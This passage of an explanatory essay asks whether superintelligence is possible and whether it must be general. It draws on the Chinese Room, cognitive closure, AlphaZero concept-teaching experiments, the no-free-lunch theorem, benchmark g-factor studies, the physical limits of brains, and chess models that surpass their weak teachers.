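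Patel asked whether the 21% to 24% of American adults who scored in the lowest band of a literacy survey could all create the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch said that they could in principle. Because the group was so large, he thought the cause of the low scores had to be what people had learned and wanted to learn, not their brains. Patel replied that the IQ scores of identical twins raised in different families have a correlation of about 0.8. Deutsch suggested that some unmeasured feature of how adults treat children might explain this.

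The suggestion seems strained, but Deutsch's main argument doesn't depend on it. Inherited differences in IQ might be differences in speed and memory, which are consistent with his argument.

### Carrying out the steps by hand

A simpler version of the argument is that if an AI is an ordinary computer program, a person with a pencil and plenty of paper could carry out its instructions one by one. Foresight Institute's *Intelligence and the Chinese Room* concludes that, if speed doesn't count, the intelligence needed to do this is in a sense equal in power to any other.

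Speed counts for a great deal in practice. Suppose that an artificial mind reaches some new theory in 10^25 operations, and a person repeats them at one a second:

10^25 seconds ÷ (3.16 × 10^7 seconds per year) ≈ 3.2 × 10^17 years

The work would take about 23 million times the age of the universe, which is about 1.4 × 10^10 years. A supercomputer that does 10^18 operations a second would finish in about four months. If a language model needs 200 billion operations for each token, the person would need over 6,000 years to produce even one by hand.

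Better methods could reduce the number of steps, as the pairing trick does for the sum. The Foresight essay argues that there must be a limit, because otherwise a person shuffling cards by hand could run a superintelligence in real time. That seems right for any fixed task, but it doesn't show how close human methods are to the limit.

Even with enough time, someone who carries out the steps may not understand the result. The philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with a rulebook for answering Chinese questions. The person could give perfect answers with no idea what they were about. A common reply is that the whole system of person, rules and notes understands Chinese, but even if it does, the person doesn't.

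One participant in the forum discussion gives a more everyday example. A child in kindergarten could learn to manipulate the symbols of logic correctly without knowing why the rules hold, and a child who forgot them could not work them out again. Likewise, after 10^25 steps, the person with the pencil would have a written theory but would still have to study it to understand it.

The pencil argument therefore shows only that people could produce the same output as any program, given an absurd amount of time. Another participant objects that Deutsch is talking about explaining, not just computing. That is a fair reading of him, but the universality of computers doesn't support that part of his claim, which is the important part. Human thinking may be more like a program than like the computer that runs it. A laptop can run both chess programs and tax programs, but the tax program still can't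 play chess.

The computer scientist Stephen Wolfram holds that beyond a low threshold, most systems can do computations as sophisticated as any other system's. But he points out in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* that brains do something narrower than computation in general. They find regularities that let them predict the world without simulating every detail, and a bigger brain could hold more of these regularities. Human languages have about 30,000 common words, while artificial neural networks can easily contain millions of "emergent concepts", most of which have no name. Wolfram leaves open how many of these concepts would be useful outside the network where they arose.

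Bigger brains also tend to have more working memory. Adults can hold about five to seven items in mind at once, which limits how complicated a sentence they can follow. "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit died" is grammatical, but most readers have to stop to work out who bit whom. If the sentence had thirty nested clauses instead of three, they would need a diagram and a lot of time. A mind with enough working memory might understand the whole sentence at once, and might find connections between distant parts that a person using the diagram would probably miss.

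### Problems, mysteries and cognitive closure

In a 1989 paper on how the brain produces consciousness, the philosopher Colin McGinn called a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts don't allow it to understand that property or theory. McGinn thinks that some natural property of the brain explains consciousness and that human minds are closed to it. Closure depends on the type of mind, so another species might find the explanation easy.

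The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes problems, which are within reach of human minds, from mysteries, which are not. A rat can learn its way through many mazes but not one that requires a turn at every prime number. According to *Cognitive closure (philosophy)*, Chomsky suggests that a species with a different cognitive structure might find some of our hard questions trivial. He also argues that abilities and limits have the same source. The inborn structure that lets children learn a human language quickly would make some other kinds of language very hard for them.

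We can reasonably expect an evolved brain to have limits, but it is very difficult to show that a given question lies beyond them. Mathematicians failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem for more than 350 years, yet it turned out to be a problem rather than a mystery. In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, Vlerick and Boudry (2017) object to McGinn's inference from psychological closure to cognitive closure. People may be able to state a theory correctly even if it never feels intuitive to them. Many physicists, for example, calculate very accurately with quantum mechanics but can't picture what it describes.

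Aids to thought have also repeatedly extended the limits of human thought. Some European mathematicians still called negative numbers absurd in the eighteenth century, but children now learn them at school. Algebra lets people reason about spaces with a hundred dimensions, which nobody can picture, and radio telescopes detect light that no eye can see. Dogs have no such aids, and nobody can explain a theorem to a dog. Language lets people learn ideas from others that they would never have found themselves, which is probably the most important difference between a dog's position and ours.

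However, the record of ideas that people eventually grasped can't show that people will always succeed, because any idea that nobody could ever grasp would be missing from it.

Some gaps may have nothing to do with intelligence. McGinn's essay *Limits of Intelligence* sets out an argument that a person could never work out what echolocation feels like to a bat just by thinking, however cleverly. The person would need to have the experience, and so would a superintelligence. McGinn doesn't conclude from closure that vastly superior minds are possible, and he guesses that humans are about nine tenths of the way to the upper limit of intelligence.

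### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to chess champions

Chess lets researchers test whether people can learn ideas from a system that is better than any of them. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted ideas from AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

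AlphaZero's neural network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers. The researchers compared the numbers along the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with those along worse lines that it had considered. They then looked for a set of weights, *v*, that gave the preferred line the higher total at every step:

*v* · *z*(preferred line) ≥ *v* · *z*(worse line)

Here *z* is the list of numbers for a position, and the dot means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results. The researchers favoured solutions in which most weights were zero, so that each solution would represent a single idea, which they called a concept. If AlphaZero preferred a line of play because that line avoided something, they reversed the inequality.

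Many of the candidates were familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so the researchers tested whether examples of a concept helped an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero choose the right moves in new positions. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers then compared the remaining concepts with patterns in human games and in AlphaZero's own games, and dropped 27.1% of them because they didn't consistently fit AlphaZero's games better than human games.

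Each grandmaster worked on a different set of three or four concepts. They first solved four puzzles per concept. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, without any verbal explanation, and finally tried new puzzles that used the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
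|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened Black's king just enough for White to give up a queen for a bishop and a knight a few moves later, a trade that players learn early not to make. The player who studied this concept solved none of the four puzzles before the teaching and two of four afterwards.

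The experiment is good evidence that people can learn some superhuman ideas, since the champions had to apply them to positions they hadn't seen. But it had only four participants and no comparison group that practised without the lessons. Some puzzles in the second set may have been easier. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may have learned to look for strange moves in general, though they think this is less likely for players who already do that routinely.

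The experiment also doesn't show what share of AlphaZero's ideas people could learn, because the researchers deliberately chose ones they had already taught to another machine. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports many human concepts inside the network, though the program had never been trained on human games. But Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied another program of grandmaster strength and could identify human concepts with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers but only 50–65% in the deeper ones. That makes the deeper layers harder to describe in familiar terms, but it doesn't show that people couldn't learn from them.

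### Finding, checking and understanding

People may be able to check or understand an idea that they couldn't have found themselves. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2^67 − 1 is the product of 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. He reportedly spent three years of Sundays finding the two numbers, but anyone can check them by hand in a few minutes. The chess champions missed AlphaZero's moves but could often follow the plans when they saw them. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the study, also describes cases in which a grandmaster mentioned AlphaZero's move but misjudged it and chose another.

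Checking a result doesn't guarantee understanding it either. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map, using a computer to check well over a thousand cases. Mathematicians accept the result, but many felt they couldn't learn from the proof why it was true. A superintelligence might produce many results like that. People could rely on them, and might even build machines based on them, without being able to explain them or notice when one didn't apply.

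A reasonable test of understanding is whether someone can use an idea in a new case, say why it works, and reconstruct it after forgetting the details. By this test, a person could fail to understand an explanation made entirely of easy sentences if it were long enough. An explanation of ten billion words would take 76 years to read at 250 words a minute without sleep, so hardly anyone would live long enough to connect the beginning with the end.

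### A difference of principle or of practice?

If thinking is computation, a person with unlimited time and paper could reproduce anything that a better mind produced, so for output the difference between quality and speed is only a practical one. Whether people could, in principle, understand everything that such a mind understood is still an open question. Nobody has identified an idea that people couldn't learn even with unlimited help, but nobody has shown that there are none. Deutsch's argument doesn't settle the question, because it doesn't show that a mind able to compute something can also explain it.

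In practice, the difference between humans and a superintelligence is real and could be very large. Deutsch himself told Patel that an ape could probably have a fully human intellect if someone made intricate enough changes to its neurons, since its brain has enough memory. He also said that an artificial device could supply a missing part of a human brain, including a part needed for mathematical insight. With changes like these, people might understand whatever a superintelligence understands. But if the difference is merely practical for that reason, so is the difference between a chimpanzee and a physicist.

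## Must a superintelligence be good at everything?

Speed, numbers and quality all affect how well a mind does a particular task. Breadth, the range of tasks a mind does well, is separate. A chess engine calculates faster than any grandmaster and finds moves that no grandmaster would, but it has almost no breadth. Most definitions of superintelligence require great breadth. Some researchers think this requirement is a mistake, because they doubt that any mind can be good at everything, or that a very powerful one would need to be.

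### Why chess engines and AlphaFold don't count

AlphaFold can predict a protein's shape from its chemical sequence alone more accurately than any biologist could. But it can't decide which protein is worth studying, plan an experiment or turn the result into a drug. People have to do the rest, so the program achieves only as much as they manage to do with it. A definition of superintelligence that didn't require breadth would also include far too much, even pocket calculators, which have been better than everyone at arithmetic for half a century.

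Chollet gives a further reason. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have a general ability to learn, and could have used it to learn something else. We can't infer this about a machine, because its skill may come entirely from the people who designed it. He concludes that no single task can demonstrate a machine's intelligence, unless the task is to learn many new skills. AlphaZero learned chess without human games, but DeepMind had to train a separate copy of it to play Go.

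### The no-free-lunch theorem

One objection to general intelligence comes from mathematics. In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready published a theorem about search, which Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, restate and extend. Suppose there are finitely many places to look and finitely many values that a place can have. A "problem" is one way of assigning values to places. A search method picks one place at a time, never the same place twice, and knows nothing about the problem except the values it has already found. Then for any two methods A and B, any number of steps and any way of scoring the values found:

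number of problems on which A scores *k* = number of problems on which B scores *k*, for every *k*

A and B therefore have the same average score over all possible problems, and neither does better than picking places at random.

Four boxes in a row are enough to show this. Each box is full or empty, and the aim is to open a full one as soon as possible. Of the 16 possible arrangements, six have exactly two full boxes. One searcher opens the boxes from left to right. Another opens them in the order 2, 3, 1, 4.

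| Arrangement (● is full) | Boxes opened, left to right | Boxes opened, middle first |
|---|---|---|
| ●●○○ | 1 | 1 |
| ○●●○ | 2 | 1 |
| ○○●● | 3 | 2 |
| ●○●○ | 1 | 2 |
| ●○○● | 1 | 3 |
| ○●○● | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 1.67 | 1.67 |

If full boxes are always side by side, only the top three arrangements can occur. The searcher who starts in the middle then needs 1.33 openings on average, while the one who goes from left to right needs 2, so a single regularity in the world is enough to make one method better than the other.

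Igel and Toussaint explain that the theorem applies to a smaller set of equally likely problems only if shuffling the places in any problem always gives a problem that is also in the set. The six arrangements in the table pass this test, but the top three alone don't. The 16 arrangements can form 65,535 different sets, and only 31 of those pass. With more boxes or more possible values, the proportion that pass quickly becomes negligible. Real problems nearly always fail the test because nearby things tend to be alike. The ground a metre from a wet patch is usually wet too, and shuffling the map would destroy that pattern.

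The theorem therefore implies little about a world with regularities, but it does show that a method's success depends on how well it fits the problems it meets. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, warns that an uneven mix of problems doesn't by itself show which method to use. For example, if full boxes were never side by side, starting in the middle would be the worse choice.

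Wolpert also points out that the theorem applies to science. On average over all possible worlds, a researcher who always trusted the method with the worst record of prediction would do as well as one who trusted the best. Scientists don't take this as a reason to stop testing theories. If the theorem ruled out general intelligence in our world, it would rule out successful science too.

### Chollet and Yudkowsky on general intelligence

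Chollet relied on the theorem in a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", where he wrote that there is no such thing as general intelligence. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called this use of the theorem "not a promising sign". Yudkowsky, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered the essay almost line by line in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

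Chollet argued that every intelligence we know of is specialised for a particular way of life, such as that of an octopus or a human. He doubted that a newborn human brain in an octopus's body would learn to control eight limbs, or even survive for more than a few days. He also cited children who grew up without human company and could not acquire language afterwards. He reasoned that if intelligence depends so much on a body, an upbringing and a set of problems, nobody can increase it indefinitely by improving the brain alone.

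Yudkowsky accepted that every mind needs some built-in assumptions, but argued that some assumptions work in far more situations than others. His example was guessing how a coin will land. A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance is perfect for one particular coin and useless for most others. Laplace's rule of succession learns from the flips:

chance of heads next = (heads so far + 1) ÷ (flips so far + 2)

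After 7 heads and 93 tails, Laplace's rule gives heads a chance of 7.8%, while the fixed rule still gives 73%. If the coin does land heads 73% of the time, Laplace's rule gets close to that figure within a couple of hundred flips, so being more general makes its predictions only slightly worse. A person is more general still. If the coin lands heads, tails, tails over and over, Laplace's rule settles on a one-in-three chance of heads, but a person soon predicts each flip almost with certainty. Yudkowsky argued that a human solves a much more general problem than an octopus does in this sense, and that this is why humans have walked on the Moon.

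He thought the octopus body was a side issue. Even if the part of the brain that controls movement could never adapt to eight limbs, people at a console could learn to steer an octopus-like robot, just as they learn to fly aeroplanes. Human brains evolved where company was reliably present, so there was no selection for a brain that develops without it. The isolated children therefore don't show that such a brain is impossible.

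Chollet also claimed that most human intelligence is not in individual brains but in civilisation, in its books, computers, mathematics and institutions. A smart human raised in the jungle, he wrote, would be "but a hairless ape". He noted that people with extremely high IQs rarely achieve equally extraordinary things, and inferred that a superhuman brain in a human body today would probably do no better than a smart person. He also inferred that no single AI could build a better AI by itself, because civilisation as a whole does that work.

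Yudkowsky replied that human brains are all nearly the same, so we can learn little from the achievements of the cleverest people about a brain 100 times as large or a million times as fast. He also pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that played Go against itself and in three days surpassed the human knowledge spread across many players and a huge store of recorded games. In the chess game between Kasparov and the World, Kasparov beat a team of thousands, which Yudkowsky took as evidence that human brains combine inefficiently. If AI researchers could think 1,000 times as fast, he would expect progress to speed up perhaps 50 times, even though their experiments would still take time, and he took this to mean that the brain is a bottleneck.

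AlphaGo Zero is weaker evidence than it seems from the MIRI reply. The rules of Go are simple and fully known, so a computer can easily play millions of games. Nobody has a simulator of the human body that would let a machine learn medicine that way. But if, as Chollet argues, most of our intelligence is stored outside our brains, in our civilisation, a new mind can use much of it by reading. Developers of language models have since shown this. Chollet gives good reasons to think that a mind needs access to a culture, but no good reason to think it couldn't get more from that culture than people do.

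### Specialists that learn quickly, and specialists that work together

The more recent *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) keeps the idea of superhuman machines but drops generality. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, is a co-author. The paper proposes replacing AGI as the field's goal with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), which it defines as intelligence that can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. It proposes measuring SAI by how quickly it learns new skills.

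Goldfeder and colleagues argue that people seem general only because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen may be the best chess player in history, but he is bad at chess compared with a program that is fairly easy to write. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, objected, much as Deutsch would, that a brain can in principle learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems with the time and memory they have.

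Their case for specialists rests partly on the no-free-lunch theorem, which supports it no better than it supported Chollet. A better argument is that resources are limited. A system that uses all its capacity on proteins should predict their shapes better than one that must also do household chores, and training on one task can harm performance on another. But when tasks share structure, as they acknowledge some do, training on one helps with the others. Single language models now translate, summarise and answer questions better than the separate programs developers used to build for each task.

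Goldfeder and colleagues also allow that a broad system might match the specialists by sending each problem to a specialised part of itself. Such a system would look general from the outside. SAI doesn't require a system to have every skill at the start, but it is still a very demanding goal, because a system that could quickly learn to beat humans at anything would need enormous breadth as a learner.

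The engineer Eric Drexler described another route in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He pictured AI as a large collection of services, each with a limited job, such as translating a document or designing a chip. Some of the services would develop new ones, so the collection could eventually cover nearly every task without any single system doing so. A well enough organised collection would be a collective superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

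The difficulty is in coordinating the specialists. To develop a drug, someone has to choose the disease, pick a protein to target, judge whether a molecule is safe and notice when a result at one stage undermines a decision at another. A coordinator could be less skilled than the specialists at each step, but it would need to know something about every step. People could coordinate the work, but if another service did, it would have much of the breadth that the arrangement was meant to avoid.

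### Do abilities go together?

The best empirical argument for generality is that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, as the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed in 1904. Krakauer (2026) reports in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that a single "general factor" typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores. This factor is a weighted average of the test scores, with weights chosen to capture as much of the variation as possible.

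Researchers have found the same pattern in AI. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 versions of leading models with scores on all 12 benchmarks in the study. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated. The best single factor accounted for 79% of the variation, compared with the little more than a twelfth expected if the benchmarks had been unrelated. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a similar result for a larger group of models. *AGC-Bench* (2026) extends the finding to creative work such as storytelling, where a common factor remained after the researchers removed the effect of skill at a reasoning puzzle.

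| Analysis | Who or what took the tests | Tests | Share of variation from one factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human studies, as summarised by Krakauer | People | Many sets of tests | 40–60% |
| Krakauer | 19 models | 5 benchmarks | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 models | 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 model versions | 12 benchmarks | 79% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 models | 6 creative domains | 82% |

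The methods differ, so small differences between the rows mean little. Some earlier work found several factors instead of one. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a study that found separate factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, though comprehension was moderately correlated with the other two.

Much of the pattern arises because newer models are better at nearly everything, as developers improve the data, methods and computing power together. In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half of the variation in the general factor. When Krakauer removed the time trend, the factor's share of the variation fell from 90% to 77%, which is still large. He also found signs that the factor is weakening as some models specialise in reasoning. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variation among models from 2023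 and early 2024, but only 64% among later ones. The later group contained just four models, so this finding may not hold up.

The cause of these correlations is also uncertain. Some psychologists think there is no single general ability, and that test scores correlate because the tests draw on overlapping mixtures of many small abilities. The AI studies also include only language models, which developers designed to be broad. The chess engine Stockfish would score zero on almost every benchmark in the table. So the correlations don't show that a highly skilled AI must be broad, but they do show that the most successful current way of building AI improves many abilities together. That makes a broad superintelligence more plausible than it would be if engineers had to build each skill separately.

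### Humanity's First Exam and the jagged profile

A system's abilities can improve together and still leave odd gaps. Its profile is jagged if it is very good at some tasks but bad at others that people find no harder. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google present a test for such gaps, with questions that are easy to explain and need no expertise. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

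A question was kept only if at least one of a panel of AI models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Four people then attempted each original question without tools, and at least three had to get it right. Each remaining question has three close variants, which makes 136 families of four, or 544 questions in all.

The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also worked out how often a model would get all four questions in a family right on four tries each, which takes 16 correct answers. By this standard the top five averaged 86%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92%. A model that is right 97% of the time would pass only 61% of families (0.97^16) if it made its mistakes at random. The actual rates are higher because models tend to fail repeatedly on the same few questions.

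About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. More thinking didn't help much with these. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned for longer, its consistent score rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones. People did best on the visual questions and worst on the mathematical ones, the reverse of the models. Zhu had left out the only benchmark with images because too few models had scores on it, so that analysis could not have shown this gap.

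The exam is good evidence that models and people find different things hard, but because the researchers chose questions that models had failed, it is weak evidence that models are worse than people at simple tasks in general. On the original questions in the final test, individual people were right 91% of the time, less often than the best models were on a single try. Nobody measured how consistent people would be over 16 answers. The gaps are also shrinking. Claude Fable 5.1 got 50% of families consistently right, and its successor, Fable 5.2, got 74%.

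### Which definitions allow gaps?

Under Good's definition, a single lasting weakness would disqualify a machine. Bostrom's phrase "virtually all", which several later definitions share, leaves room for a few weaknesses. "Levels of AGI" uses "most" in its grid, which leaves room for more. A Legg-Hutter score is an average, so strong performance in some environments can make up for failure in others. A system could even do brilliant work on a task but occasionally make absurd mistakes on the same task. That would be a particular problem under Genewein and colleagues' definition, which requires an ASI to be reliably better.

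A gap matters more when more tasks need the missing ability. If a system can't reliably tell where things are in a picture, and 30% of tasks require that, it fails at 30% of tasks and so doesn't succeed at "virtually all" of them. If it can't recognise tunes, it fails at very few. A system may also find a way round a weakness, for example by writing a program to count the mugs. Under the SAI definition, a gap disqualifies a system only if the system can't learn to close it.

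## Is there a reason for intelligence to stop near the human level?

A machine could have all the breadth that a definition requires and still be no better than people at anything. Several arguments that minds might stop at about our level are based on the physics of brain cells, evolution, and the way developers train AI systems.

### Why brains don't simply grow

The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy at rest. In Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, the journalist Douglas Fox collects reasons to think evolution couldn't make the brain much more powerful.

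A larger brain has room for more neurons, but they are further apart. Signals travel between them along fibres called axons, and longer axons mean longer delays. Thicker axons carry signals faster, but doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and raises signal speed by only about 40%. If a brain doubled in length, width and height and had to keep its old signal delays, signals would have to travel twice as fast, so the axons would have to be four times as thick. They would also be twice as long, so each would use about eight times as much energy. Thicker axons also take up more space. If the bundle of axons that joins the brain's two halves grew enough to keep them equally well connected, it would push the halves apart and cancel the benefit.

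Evolution can also make neurons smaller, as it has in primates. Humans have 86 billion neurons in 1.4 kilograms of brain, while a rodent with that many would need a brain of 45 kilograms. But neurons can't shrink much further. They fire when tiny protein valves called ion channels open, and heat alone can open a channel at random. A neuron is reliable only because it has many channels, so one false opening rarely matters. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his collaborators calculated that axons become too noisy to work at a width of about 150 to 200 nanometres. The thinnest axons in the brain probably already fire by accident about six times a second. Slightly thinner ones would do so more than 100 times a second.

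Food sets another limit. The other great apes have 20 to 40 billion neurons and spend up to eight hours a day foraging. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel thinks our ancestors could get enough energy for more neurons only because they learned to cook, which makes far more of the calories in food available.

The basic design may also have little room for improvement. The brains of honeybees, octopuses, crows and mammals look nothing alike, but the neurobiologist Gerhard Roth finds the same arrangement in the circuits they use for vision, smell and memory. When separate lineages arrive at the same solution, it is often a very good one, though it might only be the best that neurons can do. Laughlin doubts that brains have a hard limit comparable to the speed of light. In an earlier version of Fox's article, Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, he says he expects diminishing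 returns instead.

### Animals that pay for their gifts

A cheetah's light build helps it outrun a lion, but also means that it often loses its kill to lions. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel turned this kind of trade-off into a general argument against superintelligence in his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective. He calls it the "No Free Lunch principle", after the theorem about search methods, but he didn't want his case to depend on the mathematics.

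Hoel imagined a superorganism that outperforms the best-adapted species in every environment. It would have to tolerate heat better than the bacteria at deep-sea vents, reproduce faster than any microbe and hunt better than a pack of orcas. Nobody could build such a creature, even though it is easy to define. Hoel thinks the same is true of a mind that excels at every problem, because whatever adapts it to one task handicaps it at another.

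A reader replied that trade-offs are unavoidable only at the boundary of what is possible. Humans are better than lizards at a huge variety of problems, and humans could be a long way from the boundary too. Speed also has a limit, but a machine can move much slower than light and still be very fast by human standards. The reply seems right. A trade-off affects how a mind should divide its resources, but a mind with a million times a person's resources can be better than a person at both things. Bostrom's definition also only requires a superintelligence to beat people, which is much easier than beating the best specialist machine in every field.

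Hoel first published the essay in 2017. In a later note, he stands by the principle but expects to see human-equivalent general AI in his lifetime, though probably not the kind of superintelligence Bostrom describes.

### Limits of bodies and limits of minds

Most of the limits on brains don't apply to computers. Human brain size is limited because a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, but a data centre can fill a warehouse. A brain runs on about 20 watts, or 410 kilocalories a day, while a one-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as 50 million brains. The data centre may not be able to run 50 million minds, since computers may need far more energy than a brain for the same thinking, but its power supply isn't limited by how much a person can eat. Optical cables also carry signals vastly faster than axons do.

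Computer chips have their own trade-offs among size, energy and noise. Fox warned in the first article that once transistors shrank to about 10 nanometres, the presence or absence of a single boron atom would make them unpredictable. Chipmakers responded by reshaping the transistor so that it depended less on such atoms. Evolution has much less freedom to redesign, because it has to work with parts that have existed for over half a billion years. The neurobiologist Heinrich Reichert compares this to building a battleship out of modified aeroplane parts.

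In *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009), Bostrom and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg proposed a test for when people can expect to improve on evolution's work. Anyone who suggests changing an evolved organ should be able to explain why evolution hasn't already done so. Bostrom and Sandberg accept three kinds of explanation, and all three seem to fit the brain.

Conditions may have changed since the human brain evolved. A brain that needed another 400 kilocalories a day might have starved a hunter-gatherer in a bad year, but an office worker could easily eat that much more. Evolution also favours whatever leaves more descendants, which often isn't what people value. People admire a gift for number theory, for example, but it has probably never helped anyone raise more children. Finally, evolution can't produce some designs, such as a brain with optical cables, either because living cells can't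 make the parts or because the intermediate steps would leave the animal worse off.

Bostrom also argues in *Superintelligence* that people began to build a technological civilisation as soon as they were clever enough to do it. Our level is therefore more likely to be near the minimum needed for that than near the maximum for minds in general.

### Chalmers's extension premise

That higher levels exist doesn't show that anyone can reach them. The philosopher David Chalmers addressed this in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), with an argument that goes roughly as follows:

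1. If people create human-level AI, they will do it by an "extendible" method, meaning one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems.
2. They will be able to extend the method soon afterwards.
3. Extending it will produce AI that is more intelligent than any human.

Not every method of making minds can be improved to produce greater intelligence. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but parents can't produce a genius by getting better at having children. It's also unclear whether copying a brain in software could be improved in this way, because a more accurate copy is only more like the original. Machine learning is different because developers can enlarge the system, train it for longer or improve the learning algorithm.

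Chalmers considered the objection that humans might already be near the limit of possible intelligence. He replied that physics and computation may well impose limits, but it would be a striking coincidence if evolution had recently reached them. Another objection is that better minds are possible but we aren't clever enough to create them. Chalmers answered that people needn't design such a mind themselves if they can set up a process of learning or artificial evolution that finds it. He also considered diminishing returns, where each gain in intelligence is smaller than the last, though this objection mostly concerns how far AI improves after it has passed us. He allowed that a disaster or a deliberate decision could stop the process at any stage.

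The first premise is the least secure. A method might be easy to extend up to the human level and hard to extend beyond it. Genewein and colleagues point out that a learning system needs built-in assumptions to be efficient, but that those that help it early on can later limit its performance, however much computing power it gets. They still think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if we count large groups of AI systems working together.

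### How long AI took to cross the human range

In the tasks with the best records, programs reached the human level and kept improving without slowing down, which suggests that the human level is not a natural stopping point.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of AI progress, estimates that chess programs took about 49 years to go from beginner level to clearly superhuman play, and that Go programs took more than 30. Programs can cross the last part of the human range much faster. DeepMind's AlphaGo first beat a professional Go player, the European champion Fan Hui, in October 2015, and beat the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017. In ImageNet, an image-recognition contest, a person with a little practice got 12% of the images wrong, and a better-trained person got about 5% wrong. Programs beat the first error rate in 2013 and the second in early 2015.

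Chess programs took decades to go from beginner to champion level, which suggests that the difference between the two is not tiny on every scale. But the programs kept improving after they passed the champions, and the best engines now have ratings hundreds of points above any human's. Where a ceiling exists, the task determines it. For example, a careful adult can already play noughts and crosses perfectly, so even a superintelligence could not beat them.

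These examples aren't a fair sample of human abilities, because a task appears on such a list only after AI has crossed the human range. They are evidence against a general barrier at the human level, but they don't show that AI will cross the range in household work or scientific research. In chess and Go, programs could also learn by playing against themselves, whereas language models start by imitating what people have written.

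### Chess models with weak teachers

A perfect imitator of mediocre chess players would play mediocre chess, so one might expect a model trained on human work to do no better than its best sources.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested this directly. They trained small language models on lists of moves from games on the chess site Lichess, without showing them a board or giving them the rules. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The researchers then rated each model by its results in 300 games against weakened versions of Stockfish.

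The first two models reached a rating of around 1500, so the first was nearly 500 points better than the best player it had learned from. By the usual formula, a lead of 450 points means odds of about 13 to 1. The third model didn't surpass the players it had learned from.

The first two did so only at a low "temperature", a setting that controls how often a model chooses something other than its favourite option. If a model gives a move the probability *p*, then at temperature *T*:

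chance of playing the move ∝ *p*^(1/*T*)

Suppose 40% of players find the good move in some position, while the other 60% split evenly among six mistakes. At a temperature of 1, the model copies those proportions and plays the good move 40% of the time. At 0.5, it does so 73% of the time. At 0.001, which Zhang and colleagues used for their main result, it almost always plays the good move.

A low temperature therefore works like a majority vote among the players. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in an idealised setting, an imitator that keeps the temperature at 1 can't do better than the best player it imitates, because its results are the average of all the players' results. They also found that lowering the temperature made a large difference in a few positions and little in most, as one would expect if weak players usually lose through occasional blunders.

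A vote doesn't help when most voters make the same mistake. This may be why the third model failed, since the games it learned from had less varied moves. Zhang and colleagues stress that their study shows only that a model can remove errors. It gives no evidence that a model can find solutions that no human expert could. A rating of 1500 is still about 1,000 points below a typical grandmaster's.

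Imitators can surpass their sources in other ways. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) describes models that learn each subject from the people who specialise in it, and models that combine pieces of knowledge from different experts. A model of the first kind could know more law than any doctor it learned from and more medicine than any lawyer. But the framework doesn't cover models that discover skills none of their sources had.

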